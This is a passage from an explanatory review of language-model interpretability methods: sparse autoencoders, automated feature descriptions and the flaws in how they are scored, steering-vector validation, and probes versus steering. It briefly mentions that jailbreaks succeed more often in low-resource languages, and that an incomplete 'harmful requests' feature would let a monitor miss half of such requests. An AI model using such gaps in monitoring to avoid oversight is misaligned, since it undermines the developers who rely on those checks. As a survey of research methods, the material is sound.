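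Lu and colleagues named the third component differently for each of the three models and put a question mark after each name. They called Qwen's "empathetic versus blunt". Roles such as "caregiver" and "healer" were at one end and "hacker", "spy", "saboteur", "smuggler" and "robot" were at the other, so "caring versus covert" would fit at least as well. They acknowledge that these interpretations are mostly qualitative and would need steering experiments and quantitative tests to support them.

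Inspecting words instead of roles can be just as ambiguous. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) extracted ten components related to sycophancy and listed the tokens that each one most promotes. At one end were words such as "rationale" and "formally". At the other, words of agreement such as "indeed" and "sure" were mixed with fragments of code. The paper concludes that the components contain noise as well as sycophancy.

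### The Assistant Axis in other languages

The direction extracted as a model's Assistant Axis can vary with the language of the prompts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis from the Qwen model in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969. The similarity between English and the other languages averaged 0.743, and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains little of the gap. Poor translation could explain some of it, because a language model translated the prompts and nobody checked the translations.

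The default Assistant also scored lower on the English axis in other languages, particularly those with less text on the web. The model may keep less closely to its Assistant persona in languages such as Swahili, which Yoo and colleagues note would fit with the higher success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in those languages. But the score may also depend on the language itself, in which case scores in English and Swahili are not directly comparable.

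### Sparse autoencoders

PCA produces at most as many components as there are dimensions, and each one is perpendicular to the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that describes activations using many more directions, only a few of which are active at once. It has two parts:

- **Encoder:** f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)
- **Decoder:** ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns an activation h into a long list f of feature values, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_d, and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

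‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that favours descriptions with few active features. In the basic version, each feature's direction has a length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

The penalty affects which features appear. Suppose an activation is (3, 3) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions together reconstruct it with values of 3 and 3, which add up to 6. The diagonal reconstructs it alone with a value of about 4.2. Training favours the diagonal because its total is smaller, although the model may treat the activation as a combination of two things.

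SAEs are trained without concept labels, so researchers name the features afterwards. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used SAEs with about 65,000 features per layer to study how Gemma 3 4B answers as itself, plays a role and writes a story. They kept features that were active in many samples and distinguished between these settings, then reworded the prompts to remove features that depended only on the wording.

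About 60% of the features found only in the story setting remained active when the researchers reworded the instruction, but not when they gave the model a story opening to continue. These features seem to be related to starting a story, though someone who had looked only at where they were active might well have called them "storytelling". To name the remaining features, Danilov and colleagues steered the model with each one, had another language model describe the changes in its output, and checked the descriptions by hand. How closely such descriptions match a feature's activity is a separate question.

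### Information that the model does not use

All four methods describe patterns in the activations, but a pattern can exist without affecting what the model does. Belinkov makes this point about probes. A probe is trained on the activations of a model that has already been trained for its own task. The probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses this information to produce its output.

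Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy that demonstrates the difference. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations. Other researchers have found that probes can extract a lot of information even from untrained networks with random weights.

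Models sometimes use the information that probes can decode. Belinkov also cites a study by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract. This correlation does not show that a particular model uses a particular direction. If a probe can detect from a model's activations that its answer is false, the model may be lying, or it may have processed information about truth that had no influence on its answer. To find out which, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

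## Do written explanations of internal features describe what the features respond to?

A sparse autoencoder produces too many unnamed features for researchers to study each one by hand, so they have language models write the descriptions and usually score them too. Such a description is only a claim that the feature is active on texts of a certain kind. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that even an accurate description does not specify what the feature changes in the model's computation.

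### How the automated procedure works

The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and save the excerpts on which a feature is most active.
2. They show these excerpts to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. They give the description to a language model acting as the scorer, and test how well it predicts where the feature is active in other excerpts.

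OpenAI researchers introduced this procedure for single neurons in 2023. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe three common ways to do the last step:

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
- **Detection:** the scorer judges whether any token in an excerpt activates the feature.
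- **Fuzzing:** some tokens in the excerpt carry marks, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

As an invented example of simulation, take a feature that is mainly active on words for citrus fruit, and two candidate descriptions of it.

| | The | lemon | tree | died | . | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "citrus fruit" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
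| Predicted from "plants" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

"Plants" scores lower because it leads the scorer to predict a high activation on "tree". If the sentence were "The lemon rolled away", both descriptions would lead to the same predictions and get the same score. A simulation score can therefore favour the right description only if the test texts contain words for which the candidates lead to different predictions.

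Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active excerpts answered "yes" + share of inactive excerpts answered "no")

Suppose a test has 20 excerpts where the feature is active and five where it is not. A scorer that correctly classifies 16 of the 20 and four of the five has a balanced accuracy of 0.8. A scorer that always answers "yes" is right on 20 of the 25 excerpts, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

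### High scores without the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a scorer could do on these tests without using the description. Chen took the results of 1,001 past fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. The tests covered 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The scorers, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that ignores both the description and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, reached 0.979.

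The rule succeeds because of how the software builds the tests. Each active excerpt is a 17-token window centred on the token where the feature is most active, so in 91.3% of them the peak is the ninth token. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum, which nearly always includes the ninth. An inactive excerpt has no peak, so the software marks tokens at random. But it resets its random number generator for each excerpt, so the marks fall on the same positions in all of a feature's inactive excerpts, and those positions almost never include the ninth.

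The number of marks also indicates whether an excerpt is active. In active excerpts, the software marks only the more strongly active tokens, an average of 1.9 per excerpt. In inactive excerpts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the number with any activation in a typical active excerpt, an average of 3.6. A rule that answers "no" whenever an excerpt has this fixed number of marks scored 0.969.

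The website does not store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the current version of the software and had to infer which version produced the old tests. This uncertainty matters most for the positions of the marks in inactive excerpts. If the software had chosen new random positions for every excerpt, the middle-token rule would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.880, and its lead over the language models would not be statistically significant (p = 0.16). The counting rule does not depend on those positions, so its result of 0.969 is more secure.

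Chen found similar cues in other tests. The current version of delphi, a widely used open-source tool, always marks the 25th token of an inactive excerpt, and a rule based on that token alone scored 0.978. Delphi also used ten of the 50 test excerpts to generate each description. OpenAI's published data for neurons in GPT-2 XL list the five most activating sequences first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five sequences and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the sequences, so it could not have used this cue, but the comparison shows how high a score is possible without any information about individual tokens.

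### Did the cues affect the conclusions?

Chen's results do not show that the language models used the cues. The models cannot have followed the middle-token rule consistently, or they would have scored higher. In the stored tests for another 50 features, Chen found 16 excerpts per scorer on which this rule gives the wrong answer. Each of the three language models was right on 14 or 15 of them, but 16 excerpts are too few to be conclusive. The language models were somewhat more accurate on features where the counting rule did well (correlations of about 0.3). They may have used the count, or some features may be easier for any scorer. Because of the cues, a balanced accuracy of 0.838 is not, by itself, evidence for a description.

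A scorer trained on such excerpts can easily learn to predict activations without the description. Chen trained a small network to predict activations from the stored excerpts and descriptions, and it achieved a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same network trained without descriptions achieved 0.438, or 83% of that.

Researchers often use these scores to compare features, so the cues would do the most damage if they changed which features rank highest. To test this, Chen scored 49 features by simulation using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Jev's scores on centred excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on natural text, where the peak could be anywhere, and 0.512 with the scores of a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token. Chen had decided in advance to count the cue as harmful only if the second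 correlation was clearly higher than the first. It was lower, so the study did not show that centring reorders features. The test could have missed a partial reordering, however, because in simulated data it detected a distortion only when centring had a weight of at least 0.6 in the scores.

### Natural text and shuffled explanations

For the natural-text version, Chen cut 64-token windows from web pages so that the peak fell at a random position, and added windows chosen without regard to the feature. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual activations. In the shuffled condition, the scorer receives a different feature's description.

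| Prediction | Centred excerpts | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on the middle token only | 0.720 | 0.003 |
| Jev, real description | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled description | | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real description | 0.386 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled description | | 0.019 |

On centred excerpts, both language-based scorers do worse than the middle-token rule. On natural text the rule is useless, and even the best single position for all features reaches only 0.015. The shuffled descriptions are the most informative comparison because they change only the match between description and feature. Jev did better with the real description than with a shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features, so the descriptions contain information about what activates the features. The drop from 0.478 to 0.331 is harder to interpret because the natural windows are also longer and contain a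 different mix of active and inactive text.

This repair works for simulation, but fuzzing tests also need different marks. Chen shows that no rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

½ (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the marks in active and inactive excerpts differ. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If the software gave each inactive excerpt the marks of a randomly chosen active one, TV would be 0 and such rules would do no better than chance. Chen derived this design but did not build a test with it.

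### Features that miss part of their concept

Even a fair test of this kind can miss that a description is too broad. For example, a feature described as "harmful requests" might be active on only half of all harmful requests. The active excerpts in the test would all come from that half, and the inactive excerpts would usually come from random text, which seldom contains a harmful request. A scorer could therefore classify nearly every excerpt correctly, but a developer who used the feature to monitor a model would miss half of the harmful requests.

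Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method uses no written description of the feature, so a bad description cannot cause a low sensitivity score.

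They applied it to an autoencoder with about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, they kept 2,061 that were common enough to test and still active on shortened excerpts. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of those 1,347 were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

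A feature could also fail this test because GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood its examples. To check, human annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. Poor generation therefore probably explains few of the failures. Some of these features may respond to a narrower pattern that people and language models both overlook, in which case the obvious description is still too broad.

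Larger autoencoders had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages cover only fairly common features that need little context. The selection criteria excluded the rest, which made up 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders.

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified in 2024. Suppose an autoencoder has a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. If the algebra feature's direction also includes the mathematics direction, the algebra feature alone can reconstruct the activation for a text about algebra. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two, so training tends to leave the mathematics feature inactive on algebra.

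The excerpts that most activate the mathematics feature would then contain geometry and calculus, and nothing in them would lead an explainer to write "mathematics except algebra". For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

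### Descriptions that also fit other features

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's description. Selected activating examples alone are weak evidence. The evidence is moderate if the description predicts activity on new texts, and stronger if it also survives counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The standard scores provide moderate evidence at best, because they test each description against one feature at a time.

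*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that in the largest public collection of descriptions by human experts, 82.1% of the features shared a description with another feature. The paper suggests this happens because an autoencoder can have millions of features and there are far fewer short phrases to describe them. Language models did not cause the problem, since people wrote these descriptions.

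If ten features each respond to a different group of plural nouns, the description "plural nouns" could score well for all ten. The paper proposes discrimination scoring, which gives a description a higher score when it distinguishes its feature from others. A description can be accurate even if it fits several features, but a researcher who claims to have found a model's "honesty feature" should check how many other features "honesty" would also describe.

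Better counterexamples can also expose a description that is too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) searches for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, then uses them to test and revise the description. For the citrus feature, a sentence like this about an olive tree would count against "plants", whereas a random sentence about tax law would not help choose between "plants" and "citrus fruit".

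Abstract labels need to be tested with both counterexamples and paraphrases, as in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). A language model receives the tokens and passages that most activate a supposed reasoning feature and proposes a pattern the feature might detect. It then writes counterexamples meant to refute the proposal. It also paraphrases the activating passages, keeping the reasoning but changing the vocabulary, syntax or style. The feature should stay active on the paraphrases if it detects reasoning, but not if it detects certain turns of phrase.

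### Good scores on random networks

A description can be accurate without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models that had random parameters and so could not have learned any concepts from text. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder.

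The fuzzing scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. The scores were close to chance only in a control condition where each occurrence of a word received a new random vector. This suggests that random networks score high because they still represent each token consistently, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. In one untrained network, for example, a feature was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant instructors or shoes.

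Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads across different tokens using entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token t. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high scores. Random networks had few such features, and their entropy did not rise in the same way. The trained models therefore contained more abstract features than the random networks, but the average score did not reflect this difference.

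A description can also differ greatly from the evidence. In a network with random parameters, one feature was active on the token "Stark" in all of its top examples, where the token appeared in the names of the town Starkville, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. Llama described the feature as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. An average score of 0.9 is therefore little evidence that training succeeded unless a random baseline scores much lower on the same test.

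### Testing the feature separately from its description

A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may have no clear pattern, the explainer may have missed the pattern, or the scorer may have misapplied a good description. Paulo and Belrose use an intruder task that needs no description. A judge sees five excerpts, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

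They tried the task themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time for a third of the features. Across features, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can probably replace people on this task. Another method takes less compute and checks whether activating excerpts have similar sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of their content), but its correlation with the human results was only 0.48.

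The intruder task also marks tokens in each excerpt, and in the intruder these are chosen at random. Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder about as many marks as the other excerpts have on average, but given what Chen found in fuzzing tests, a baseline that picks the intruder from the marks alone would still be useful. Success on the task shows that a feature's examples share a recognisable pattern, but not which words describe the pattern. Nor does it show that the model learned the pattern, since a single-word feature from a random network would presumably pass.

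*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates descriptions without using activating texts. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature. The trained system also works on features that were not in its training data. The method avoids errors caused by unrepresentative excerpts, but its descriptions still need testing against texts.

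The software in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects descriptions from three explainers and results from three scoring methods, then helps human researchers diagnose each feature in three stages.

| Stage | Possible diagnosis | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary |
| Explanation | Well explained | The descriptions capture the pattern in the examples |
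| Source of failure | Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending |
| | Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone |
| | Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern |

A new description may fix the problem when the old one missed syntax or context, but it cannot fix incoherent splitting, which is a fault in the autoencoder. The software checks for splitting first because each half of a split concept can look clear when researchers examine it alone.

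DECODE treats agreement among explainers as a sign of reliability, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explainers may share biases. They add the scoring methods as a further check and have people label a first set of features by hand. A classifier then extends these labels to the remaining features. In a case study, this let three experts diagnose 16,384 features. Extending the labels this way assumes that features with similar scores and similar agreement among explainers have the same diagnosis, so people still need to check a sample of the classifier's labels.

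## Does steering with a direction show that it has the right name?

A description of a feature, however accurate, covers only the texts that activate it. To find out what a direction does inside the model, researchers steer with it. They add a multiple of the direction v to the activations while the model writes,

h ← h + αv

and compare the output with what the model writes otherwise. If the output changes, the direction affects behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show.

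Sadeghi and Becker steered three models along their "unknown" direction. On trivia questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share of "I don't know" replies rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions that disturbed unrelated text just as much raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points. The effect therefore depends on the direction, not just on disrupting the model. But the effect doesn't show whether the direction should be called "unknown" or "abstention", because both names predict more "I don't know" replies.

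A random direction is also an easy comparison to beat. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests directions meant to make a model carry out a simple word task. In a Qwen model, the task direction had a normalised effect of 0.544, which was larger than the 0.175 of a random direction of the same length but smaller than the effects of three non-random comparison directions, which ranged from 0.612 to 0.665. In a Llama model, the task direction had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.085. The comparisons therefore supported the name in the Llama model but not in the Qwen model, and the random direction alone would not have revealed this difference.

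### The competing-target test

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison. A steering vector comes from a contrast between two conditions, and anything that differs between them can contribute to its effect. An instruction to reason like a Kantian differs from a neutral instruction both in calling for an ethical framework and in specifying which one. A "Kantian" vector built from this contrast might just make the model sound more like a moral philosopher.

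They compared Kantian deontology, in which an act is right if it follows the right kind of rule, with act utilitarianism, in which only the resulting welfare counts. The test has five steps:

1. **Build matching vectors.** For 64 moral dilemmas, Xu and Sun recorded the activation at the end of the prompt under a neutral instruction and under one that named and defined a framework. The average difference over a set of dilemmas is the vector for that framework. They built the Kantian and utilitarian vectors from the same dilemmas in the same way.
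2. **Steer on new dilemmas.** They added each vector while the model answered eight other dilemmas. They also tried simply instructing the model to use each framework, to check that the scores could detect a difference.
3. **Score every response for both frameworks.** A separate language model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard used, its application to the case and its support for the conclusion. Dividing the total by 6 gives a score between 0 and 1.
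4. **Compare the scores.** If Y_K and Y_U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and Δ is the change from the unsteered response, then for the Kantian target:
   - selectivity = ΔY_K − ΔY_U
   - specificity = Y_K with the Kantian vector − Y_K with the utilitarian vector
5. **Test whether the difference is too small to matter.** Xu and Sun set the margin at 1/12, or half a rubric point. They count a pair of vectors as below the margin if the upper 95% bound on its specificity is less than 1/12 and a second significance test agrees.

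The definitions for the utilitarian target swap the two frameworks. Xu and Sun report the average of the two specificities, which equals the average selectivity of the two vectors because the unsteered scores cancel. The last step matters because a difference could be non-significant just because the study was too small.

In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either talk to the student and follow school policy or falsify evidence. The OLMo model's responses received these scores:

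| Condition | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Kantian instruction | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Kantian vector | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The instruction has a selectivity of 0.17 − (−0.83) = 1.00. Both vectors have a selectivity of 0, and the pair has a specificity of 0.

The averages over the eight dilemmas were similar:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
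|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of naming the framework | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Selectivity of naming and defining it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound on the vectors' specificity | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pairs with identical responses at the higher dose | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Instructions raised one score and lowered the other, whereas the two vectors had about the same effect as each other on each score. The vectors sometimes produced identical responses, which no judge could have told apart. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical responses differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of them were the same as the unsteered response.

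These results are less decisive than they look, because the vectors changed the responses too little to distinguish between two frameworks. The largest dose was only a sixth to a half of the natural difference in activations between the two instructions. The total change in the two scores was below 1/12 in 14 of the 15 cases that Xu and Sun examined.

When the dose was raised to twice the natural difference, the average specificity was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. The OLMo figure exceeds the margin of 1/12, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, and response quality fell below the study's limits. The Llama and Qwen estimates are too uncertain to rule out a difference as large as the margin. So the two vectors may not be strictly interchangeable at higher doses, but they still produce far less separation than an instruction does.

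The method did work when Xu and Sun applied it to an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. At twice the natural difference, the average specificity was 0.28, 0.22 and 0.28 in the three models, and each vector moved responses towards its own tone. A general failure of steering or of the test therefore does not explain the poor result for the ethical frameworks.

### Shared and specific parts

The geometry of the vectors helps to explain the difference. Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that separates them:

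v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, then

‖s‖² = (1 + c)/2 and ‖d‖² = (1 − c)/2

In Llama and Qwen, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the shared part accounts for 95% of the squared length and the specific part for 5%. In OLMo, the similarity was 0.85, and the specific part accounts for about 8%.

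Two vectors with a similarity of 0.90 could be (0.975, 0.224) and (0.975, −0.224), with d as the second axis. Most of what either one adds to an activation is the same 0.975. If the effect of steering is proportional to the size of the push, either vector separates the frameworks only about 22% as well as a push of length 1 along d. The optimistic and pessimistic vectors had similarities between 0.2 and 0.5, so by the same formula either would separate optimism from pessimism about 50% to 63% as well as a push of length 1 along the difference between them.

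The shared part seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It is closer to the direction for an instruction to use an unnamed ethical framework than to the direction for a filler paragraph of similar length. The directions for three other ethical frameworks also contain it. Even "ethical framework" may be too narrow a name, because the part shared by the directions for an economic and a legal perspective has a similarity of about 0.7 to the part shared by the ethical frameworks.

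Steering with the shared part alone moved responses towards the Kantian framework, a seventh to a third as far as an instruction did. Random directions of the same length also moved responses that way, though usually less far. Someone who only compared responses steered with the Kantian vector to unsteered ones could therefore have reported a success, even though the utilitarian vector pushes responses the same way.

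The vectors were also very stable. Kantian vectors built from different samples of dilemmas had similarities of 0.98 to 0.99 with each other, as did the utilitarian ones. The vectors resemble the classmates' honesty ratings from 1934, which were reliable but mostly reflected a general impression.

Removing the shared part only partly solves the problem. At its natural length, the direction that separates the frameworks was about 10% as selective as an instruction, no better than a random direction of the same length as the framework vectors. Larger doses reached 25% to 40% before quality fell too far. Xu and Sun also replaced the activations at the last prompt token, at every layer, with those produced by a Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The responses still barely differed, so the model probably relies on the activations at the instruction's own tokens while it writes. A vector's failure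 to steer a model therefore doesn't show that the model has no representation of Kantian reasoning.

The study covers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only the main configuration was tested on a further 24 dilemmas. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, led to the same classifications in the main experiment, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34, and no people checked the scores. The result also depends on the choice of competitor, since a vector that differs from one neighbour may still be indistinguishable from another. But the test is practical wherever a response can be scored for two competing targets, such as opposing political positions, and it can reject a name that a random baseline would have accepted.

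### Reading a property and changing it

Researchers often find a direction with a probe and then steer with it, assuming that the same direction suits both tasks. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but directions between the two usually did better. The best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe in 59 of 60 cases, which covered ten layers in each of three models for both concepts.

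The earlier example of true and false statements shows how this can happen. Its probe, (1, −0.8), used the second number only to cancel noise. Adding the probe to an activation also lowers that second number, even though its average is the same for true and false statements. The model then receives an unusual activation, and the change has little to do with truth.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. A probe is a rule for turning activations into scores, but adding it to an activation treats it as a movement through activation space. They call this a "type mismatch" that is harmless only if the space has Euclidean geometry. For activations that directly determine the output probabilities, they propose converting the activation into the probability-weighted average of the vectors for all possible next tokens, then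 adding the probe to that average. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this "dual steering" changes the target concept while disturbing other predictions as little as possible.

In one test, a Gemma model was steered towards third-person verbs after the words "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering also raised the probability of the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from words such as "maintain" to third-person forms such as "maintains". Such side effects matter for naming because a change in behaviour may come from them instead of the named concept.

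The mean difference can steer less well than probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicting instructions, such as a request for JSON and a request for plain text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean difference separated the two cases best but reached only 0.156 on the paper's measure of steering success, and it caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, reached 0.530. Another setting appeared to score 0.276, but 98.3% of its responses were repetition loops, so automatic scoring can count broken text as successful steering.

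Sometimes no direction works for steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways to turn a probe for correct answers into an intervention. None consistently improved answers to new questions, although the evaluations were small. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists similar gaps in other areas, including tool-using agents that fail to act even though a probe decodes the relevant information almost perfectly. It also cites the reverse case, in which steering works but a probe does not. A paper that reports a "truthfulness direction" should therefore say whether the evidence comes from probing, steering or both.

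### Why steering works unevenly

Steering can also work for one concept and fail for another that looks just as simple. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the mean difference between answers with and without the target behaviour. When the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so successful steering doesn't show that a direction is the only one that fits the name.

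Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how well the two groups of activations separate:

SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (total variance in group 1 + total variance in group 0)

In the example of true and false statements, the mean difference is (3, 0) and each group has a total variance of 5, so the ratio is 9/10. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's choice between two answers. In simulated data with a known true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction.

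The simulation assumes that a single true direction exists, and the results from real models are only correlations on multiple-choice questions. A high ratio also doesn't show that the name is right. If two groups differ in several ways, every difference can add to the separation, so a misnamed direction may steer reliably.

How well steering works also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, took activations from intermediate layers and applied the step that a model normally uses after its last layer to choose the next token. Steering tended to work better where this gave the right token for a larger share of prompts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concepts in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both the share and the steering effect are close to zero. Among the other concepts, the correlation was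 only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

A failed steering experiment at one layer is weak evidence against a direction's name. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer had no effect. Billa proposes that adding a direction works when the model's output step translates that direction into the intended token. Billa tested this mainly on one-token answers. A demonstration with refusals in a small Llama model gave some preliminary support beyond single tokens, but the explanation may not apply to honesty or other properties of whole responses.

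### Concepts or probable answers?

Most of this work assumes that models represent concepts as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for the hypothesis across many concepts, including sentiment, truthfulness and political perspective. Some of this evidence is causal. For example, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge.

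Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, so the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Papers such as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) give theoretical reasons to expect linear structure, but Lee and colleagues note that the proofs cover only the last layer. Researchers usually steer at earlier layers.

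Lee and colleagues also point out that evidence for one concept does not transfer to another, even if the two share a name. One study of "gender" changed "king" to "queen", while another examined stereotypes in sentences about nurses. Probing for the wrong concept can also miss linear structure. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

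*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual interpretation of directions labelled "correctness", "safety" or "social bias" in question answering by arguing that they track the probability the model assigns to each answer. An answer's basin is the set of all responses that give that answer, and its mass is their total probability. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" with probability 0.3, "It's Canberra" with probability 0.2 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4. Canberra's basin then has a mass of 0.5, more than Sydney's 0.4, although "Sydney" is the most probable single response.

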